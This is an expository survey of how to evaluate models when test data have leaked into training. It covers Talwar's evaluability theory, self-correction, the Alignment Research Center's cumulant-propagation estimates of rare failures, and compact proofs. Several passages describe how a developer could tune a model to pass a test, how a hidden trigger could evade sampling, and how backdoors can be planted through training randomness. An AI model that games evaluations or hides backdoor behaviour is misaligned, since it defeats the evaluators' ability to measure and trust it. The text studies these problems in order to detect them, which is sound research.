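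To separate the other two, Recht and colleagues compared models. If years of tuning had produced gains only on the old images, the newest models should have lost the most accuracy. But the order of the models hardly changed, and on ImageNet the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points. A five-point improvement on the old test corresponded to about 5.5 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly by using only the easiest new images.

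This evidence is indirect, since a bias that was the same for every model would not affect the slope. It also concerns models that people had tuned, but not trained, on the test images, whereas a language model may have trained on the test itself.

### Evaluation when no test data are fresh

Talwar (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, asks what an evaluator can learn if the developer has seen every test question and answer. The developer and the evaluator get the same n inputs, drawn at random from a distribution D, with the correct answers. The developer can then build any model. The evaluator sees the model's outputs on those inputs and has to estimate the model's failure probability on D.

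The answer depends on how concentrated D is. For a sequence of numbers a₁, a₂, …, Talwar calls D {a_t}-amenable if, for every t, there is a set U_t of at most t inputs with

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}(x \notin U_t) \le a_t.$$

D is amenable if the sequence a_t gets arbitrarily close to zero, so that a finite set of inputs can cover nearly all of the probability. Suppose the i-th most common question has probability proportional to 1/i², a power law. The hundred most common questions then cover more than 99% of the probability. For a uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1, every finite set of inputs has probability zero, so a_t is 1 for every t.

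Any distribution over text is technically amenable, because the possible texts can be listed one by one. The number of questions needed to cover most of the probability depends on how quickly a_t falls. If the power law has an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2, covering 90% takes nearly six billion questions.

#### Why concentration makes evaluation possible

When a few questions make up most of the traffic, a chatbot that has memorised their answers will answer most customers correctly. Talwar gives the example of a transit agency's chatbot that riders often ask about the price of a monthly pass. Removing that question from the test because it appears in the training data would give a less accurate estimate of how often the chatbot answers riders correctly.

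The evaluator splits the sample in two and notes which inputs appear in the first part. It then measures the failure rate on the second part, counting every input that was not in the first part as a failure. Suppose k inputs carry all but a share γ of the probability. For true/false questions, the estimate is within 3α + γ of the true failure rate, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, if the total sample is

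$$n = \frac{k\ln(k/\delta)}{\alpha} + \frac{2\left(k\ln 2 + \ln(2/\delta)\right)}{\alpha^2}.$$

The first term is the number of draws needed to see nearly all the common inputs. With k = 100, γ = α = 1% and 95% confidence, the formula gives about 1.6 million draws for an error of at most four percentage points. With fresh test data, Hoeffding's inequality gives about 1,200 draws for the same error and confidence.

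Much of this difference comes from the factor k in the second term. A random sample contains some common questions slightly too often and others too rarely. A developer who knows the true frequencies could build a model that fails only on the under-represented questions, so that its measured failure rate is too low. With k equally likely questions, the measured rate can be too low by roughly 0.4√(k/n), or four percentage points for 100 questions and 10,000 draws. Talwar proves that a dependence on k of this kind is unavoidable in the worst case.

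Talwar gives a version that estimates from the sample how concentrated D is, so the evaluator doesn't have to know this in advance. Its upper limit is valid for any distribution, but is too high to be useful if D is spread out.

#### Why spread-out distributions make it impossible

The proof compares two models that both memorise the n test inputs. On every other input, one model is right and the other is wrong. Their test records are identical, as with Srivastava's safe and unsafe models, so both get the same estimate, and for at least one of them it is off by at least half the gap between their failure rates. That gap is the probability of drawing an untested input. For the uniform distribution on an interval, one model never fails and the other practically always does, so the best estimate the evaluator can give is 50%, however large n is.

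This theorem assumes a worst-case developer, and Talwar leaves open whether reasonable restrictions on developers would allow better estimates. For real models, the result shows only that a score on questions the model has seen needs further argument to support it.

Real traffic may also be less concentrated than it looks. Talwar cites a study in which more than 30% of ChatGPT prompts fell into 66 tasks, and a count of Reddit comments in which 10,000 words made up nearly 93% of all word occurrences. A moderate number of words could therefore be enough to test a system that reads single words aloud. But prompts within one task can be worded in countless ways, and each wording is a separate input under the theorem. Grouping prompts helps only if the chatbot behaves the same way on every prompt in a group.

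### Recovering correct answers with extra queries

An evaluator who can get fresh questions with correct answers can run an ordinary test. Often only the questions are easy to get. Talwar shows that an evaluator who can run the model on further inputs can sometimes do without new answers by using a self-corrector, a tool that Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced for checking computer programs.

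Suppose the evaluator knows that the correct answer c is a linear function over a finite field, such as the whole numbers from 0 to 6 with arithmetic modulo 7. Linear here means that c(x + y) = c(x) + c(y) for all inputs. For any r, it follows that

$$c(x) = c(x+r) - c(r).$$

The evaluator picks r uniformly at random and computes f(x + r) − f(r) from the model's outputs. If c(x) = 3x modulo 7 and the model is wrong only at x = 2, choosing r = 4 gives f(6) − f(4) = 4 − 5 = 6 modulo 7, which is the correct value of c(2), without running the model at 2.

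Since r is uniform, so is x + r. If the model is wrong on a share η of all inputs, each of the two outputs is wrong with probability η, and the corrected answer is wrong with probability at most 2η. This holds for every x, including those where the model is wrong. With η = 5%, one corrected answer is wrong at most 10% of the time, and the majority of 15 independent corrected answers is wrong less than 0.01% of the time.

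Self-correction also makes the old test answers useful again. Suppose the target is a linear function with many input bits and an output of 0 or 1, and a model has memorised the correct answers to 30 published questions but follows a different linear function c′ everywhere else. It gets all 30 right. But x + r and r are almost never on the published list, so the corrected answer is almost always c′(x). Two different linear functions disagree on half of all inputs, so about 15 corrected answers will differ from the published ones.

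In Talwar's general method, the evaluator checks the corrected answers against the old labelled data, then uses fresh unlabelled inputs to measure how often the model's answers differ from the corrected ones. For linear functions of d bits, this takes roughly d/α² inputs of each kind, ignoring logarithmic factors. The estimate can exceed the true failure rate by a constant multiple of that rate.

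An evaluator with about d correct labels could also solve linear equations for c and compute the answer to any new question directly. Self-correction is more useful when a small share of the labels are wrong, because finding c is then believed to be computationally hard, but Talwar's method still works efficiently.

#### How far self-correction reaches

The method derives the correct answer to one question from answers to others, so the evaluator has to know an equation that connects them. No such equation gives the right reply to a grieving customer from the right replies to other, randomly chosen customers. Talwar also covers functions that depend on only a few of their inputs and polynomials of low degree with few terms. These results require the input distribution to be close to uniform, although the linear case also allows some other simple distributions.

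Weaker relations exist for language models. The correct option in a multiple-choice test stays correct when the options are reordered, and a reworded question should get the same answer. Talwar compares the reordering check to self-correction. These checks can expose memorised text, but a developer can also train on the reordered and reworded versions. Xiao and Cheng examined models that had trained on the rewordings and could not detect the contamination by comparing originals with rewordings. They could detect it only with newly written questions.

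## Estimating behaviour from the weights instead of from samples

A network's weights and the distribution of its inputs together determine its average output, so an evaluator with white-box access could in principle calculate that average without test data. An exact calculation is infeasible for all but the smallest networks, but an approximation might be good enough. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical AI safety research organisation, aims to find approximations that need no more computation than sampling to reach the same error.

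### Three one-in-a-million conditions

Suppose a scorer flags an output only if three conditions all hold, and each holds for one random input in a million. If the evaluator knows from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, then

$$p = 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} = 10^{-18}.$$

In an example from the Alignment Research Center, plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to find one failure. Estimating the three conditions separately would take roughly three million samples, a million for each.

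That many samples would give only a very rough estimate. Each condition holds once on average in a million inputs, and there is a 37% chance that it never does. All three conditions show up at least once only about 25% of the time, so the product of the measured rates is zero about 75% of the time. With 100 million inputs per condition, which is still a tiny fraction of 10¹⁸, each rate would have a relative standard error of 10%, and the product about 17%.

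Independence is harder to establish. Suppose a hidden trigger makes all three conditions hold together on one input in a billion. Each condition would still hold about once in a million inputs, but the failure probability would be 10⁻⁹, a billion times the estimate. Three million samples would have a 0.3% chance of including the trigger. The evaluator therefore has to derive independence from the network itself, a step the example assumes has been done.

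### The matching sampling principle

The center conjectures that every network architecture has an estimation method that does at least as well as random sampling with the same computation, provided the method is given a short explanation of the particular network's structure. This general conjecture is called the matching sampling principle.

Write M_θ for a network with parameters θ, with the scorer included, and π for the explanation, which may be at most a constant multiple of the length of θ. The estimator G may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network. In a first version of the principle, its error has to satisfy

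$$\left(G(\theta,\pi,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\right)^2 \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(x)].$$

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average over 1/ε² random samples.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the average and the estimator could copy it. The center therefore gives the network a second input c, the context, and asks for the average over x in a randomly chosen context:

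$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right].$$

For the airline's chatbot, c might be the customer's booking details and x the wording of the question. If c has 100 bits, there are about 10³⁰ different averages, far too many to list in the explanation.

The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which the center has not formally defined. Roughly, it must not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose a function takes 20 bits, the available explanation suggests an average output of 0, and the function returns 1 on all of the hundred inputs we try. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, while a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because the explanation gives no reason to expect a 1 on any other input. If the function always returns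 1, the center expects that a short explanation of this exists, but until someone supplies it, the mechanistic estimate is far less accurate than the sampled one.

An explanation nobody can find is useless, so the center also states a stricter version in which a second procedure builds the explanation while the network trains. This procedure may use at most a constant multiple of the compute used for training.

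A method that only matches the accuracy of sampling would not be enough for rare failures. For a failure with a small probability p, the variance is about p, so a method that matches N runs can have a squared error of about p/N. Always answering zero has a squared error of p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/N. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained*, an online explainer, also notes that zero is very accurate in absolute terms for such events. ARC hopes that a mechanistic method that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, but the principle does not guarantee this.

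### Means and variances through one ReLU layer

Cumulant propagation, the center's main method so far, calculates summary statistics of a network's internal values, one layer at a time. The simplest useful version tracks means, variances and covariances. Take again the two-unit network

$$g(x) = \max(0,\,3x_1-4x_2) + \max(0,\,4x_1+3x_2)$$

with independent standard normal inputs, so that the sums inside the units are independent and normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. If Z is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and φ is the standard normal density, then

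$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,Z)] = \mu\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma),$$

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0,Z)^2] = (\mu^2+\sigma^2)\,\Phi(\mu/\sigma) + \mu\sigma\,\varphi(\mu/\sigma).$$

With μ = 0 and σ = 5, each unit's output has a mean of 1.99 and a variance of 12.5 − 3.98 = 8.52, so g has a mean of 3.99 and a variance of 17.0. Both are exact, while the average of 1,000 random runs would have a standard error of 0.13.

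For a deeper network, the procedure has five steps.

1. Start with the mean vector μ and covariance matrix Σ of the inputs.
2. Multiply by the layer's weights W. The mean becomes Wμ and the covariance matrix WΣWᵀ.
3. Treat the results as normal, and use the two formulas to find the mean and variance of each unit's output.
4. Multiply the covariance between each pair of different units by Φ(μᵢ/σᵢ)Φ(μⱼ/σⱼ), the product of their separate chances of being on.
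5. Repeat for every layer. The mean at the output is the estimate.

The approximation in step 4 works well for weakly correlated units. For two units with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.2, it gives an output covariance of 0.050, while the correct value is 0.053. For a unit's output variance (its covariance with itself), it would give 0.25 instead of 0.34, so step 3 handles the variances separately. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) removed this adjustment and a related one, and the error then stopped shrinking as networks got wider.

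### Adding higher cumulants

After the first hidden layer, the values inside the units are no longer exactly normal. In a wide random network each one is a sum of many weakly dependent terms, so it is close to normal, but small departures matter in the tails. The error is easy to see in the output of g, which is a sum of only two terms. A normal distribution with g's mean and variance gives P(g > 10) ≈ 0.073, while the true value is 0.095. For P(g > 25) it gives 1.8 × 10⁻⁷, while the true value is 2.0 × 10⁻⁴, more than a thousand times as large.

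Cumulants are a series of statistics that describe such departures. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and the third-order ones measure asymmetry. For a normal distribution, every cumulant from the third order up is zero. The third cumulant of g is κ₃ ≈ 81.6, and including it gives

$$P(g>t) \approx 1-\Phi(z) + \frac{\kappa_3}{6\sigma^3}\,(z^2-1)\,\varphi(z), \qquad z = \frac{t-\mu}{\sigma},$$

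where μ and σ are now the mean and standard deviation of g. The estimates become 0.103 and 4.7 × 10⁻⁶. The second is still about 43 times too low, but that is a large improvement.

Each higher order of cumulant takes much more computation. A layer of 256 units has 65,536 entries in its covariance matrix, 16.8 million third-order cumulants and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, counting repeats. Wu and colleagues found a way to compress the highest order they track, which speeds up the calculation by a factor of about the width.

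### Results on random networks

Wu and colleagues tested the method on multilayer perceptrons (plain networks of fully connected layers) with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The method uses the weights of one particular network to estimate that network's average output over inputs. Most theory about random networks instead describes how the output for a fixed input varies from one random network to another.

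For a fixed depth, they prove that tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ, where n is the width. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², while the best version of their method takes time proportional to n/ε². Their method is therefore faster by a factor of n, apart from constants not determined by the theory. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and they expect it to extend to ReLUs. The proof also requires ε² to shrink at least as fast as 1/n².

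The main experiment in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* used five random ReLU networks with four hidden layers of width 256, and 17 billion samples to obtain reference values. Cumulant propagation beat plain sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed fewer than 1/100 as many arithmetic operations for the same error. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads inputs more evenly than random draws, improved on plain sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

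The advantage shrinks quickly as networks get deeper. At width 256, the advantage was a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and roughly 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the version that tracked fourth-order cumulants did worse than sampling. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error grows as (L/n)ᴷ for L hidden layers. For K = 3, going from 4 layers to 32 would then multiply the squared error by 8³ = 512, while sampling error does not grow with depth.

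The operation counts for cumulant propagation also understate how much computation the researchers' program does, because they leave out duplicate calculations that an efficient program could skip. Measured by running time, cumulant propagation still beat sampling in networks with two hidden layers, but it was often slower in deeper networks.

An estimate for a single network also has no confidence interval. The theorem limits only the average error over random networks, so some networks could have much larger errors. It does not apply to trained networks.

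#### Rare outputs

To test the method on small probabilities, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a check of whether the value exceeds 3. They gave cumulant propagation about as many operations as 5,695 runs of the network. Plain sampling with that many runs is nearly useless for probabilities much below 1/5,695, or 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. It outperformed the alternatives until the probabilities were nearly 10,000 times below 1/5,695, after which no method was much better than an estimate of zero.

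The alternatives were plain sampling, two ways of extrapolating from sampled statistics, and always answering zero. They did not include importance sampling or multilevel splitting. In an earlier post, *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center reported that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling. It is unclear whether the new result changes that, because the two approaches have not been compared on these networks.

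#### Deeper random networks

*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest that the center then opened to improve on its algorithms. The contest began with random networks of eight hidden layers, and entries from the summer of 2026 dealt with 32. Henry (2026), in *Stabilizing Cumulant Propagation at Depth 32*, tried to keep the calculation stable over that many layers. Pepper (2026), in *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations*, carries means, second moments and a compressed form of the third cumulants through all 32 layers, and adds a correction learned from examples. That correction makes the estimate less purely deductive, because it relies on new networks resembling the ones it was learned from.

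### Compact proofs

Understanding part of a trained network can also shorten a proof about it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list.

With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴ ≈ 16.8 million possible lists. Running the model on all of them proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is as long as the list of inputs. A shorter proof uses the fact that the model pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. It has to show that the attention and copying outweigh the influence of the other numbers. This can be checked for a few numbers at a time, and there are only 64³ = 262,144 combinations of three. Lists that pass the check count as correct and the rest count as errors,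 so the result is a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy.

The guarantee gets weaker because the proof must cover the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained. Suppose the right answer leads by 9 points, and ten unexplained effects each add or subtract 1 point. If their signs are random, the model errs only when all ten are negative, which happens once in 1,024 cases. A proof that uses only the size of each effect has to allow for a total of −10, so it can't certify any case. A mechanistic estimator could assume the signs are independent and estimate 1 in 1,024, but the estimate would be wrong if they were not.

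Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies and found that a more faithful understanding of the model gave tighter limits. They identified the build-up of unexplained errors as a key obstacle. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues followed up with *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), which studied networks that combine rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs ran about three times as fast as checking every input and guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks. These networks have only 120² = 14,400 possible inputs, so their accuracy can also be measured by running every input.

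### Can such methods reach trained models?

Training can create dependencies that low-order cumulants miss. Suppose three units independently output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a fourth outputs their product. Any three of the four are independent, so all the covariances and third-order cumulants between different units are zero. But any three determine the fourth. A method that stops at the third order would treat all four as independent, and tracking every fourth-order cumulant in a wide layer takes a lot of computation.

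The Alignment Research Center therefore wants to give the estimator "advice" about which higher-order cumulants matter, and to update the advice at every training step. It compares this plan to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case, but it does not have the inductive step. Wu and colleagues used cumulant propagation to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16, but this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less accurate once the weights were no longer random.

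The Alignment Research Center acknowledges in its contest announcement that it is hard to design good methods for trained networks, even tiny ones. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a staff member writes that the center does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate. He adds that it would be a serious warning sign if the center kept failing to produce good small examples.

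It is also unclear whether the unexplained part of a trained network will behave like random noise. If training leaves structure there too, even a perfect method for random networks would be little progress toward one for trained networks. The center is betting that it can handle this structure piece by piece as training adds it.

Cryptography gives a reason to doubt that finished weights can always be analysed. According to the same staff member, most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that its code reveals nothing beyond its inputs and outputs. Nobody could analyse a network scrambled this way from its weights alone, which is why the center wants to watch the training process. Watching may not be enough if the developer is dishonest, because for some training methods the white-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues can be planted by tampering with the random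 numbers used in training. An observer would also need to know that those numbers were really random.

No formula describes what an airline's customers will ask, so the Alignment Research Center would learn the input distribution from samples and analyse only the model mechanistically. The staff member argues that training may have optimised a model to look safe, whereas nothing has optimised customers' questions to fool the evaluator. The estimate would still depend on whether the sampled questions resemble future ones. It would also need a scorer that the method can analyse. The center proposes using a second neural network as the scorer and treating it and the model as one function, so the scorer's mistakes would carry over into the estimate.

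*Returning to ARC*, a 2026 post by the center's new executive director, divides the programme into two bets. He thinks the first, that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, is very likely to be right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity was. He gives the center about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the center will find out within 6 to 12 months. These are his personal estimates, and he chose to lead the programme, so a sceptic might well give lower odds of success. He notes that nobody can yet work out from the weights of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 how often it will solve simple, randomly generated mathematics problems, and that the only way to find out is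 to run it.
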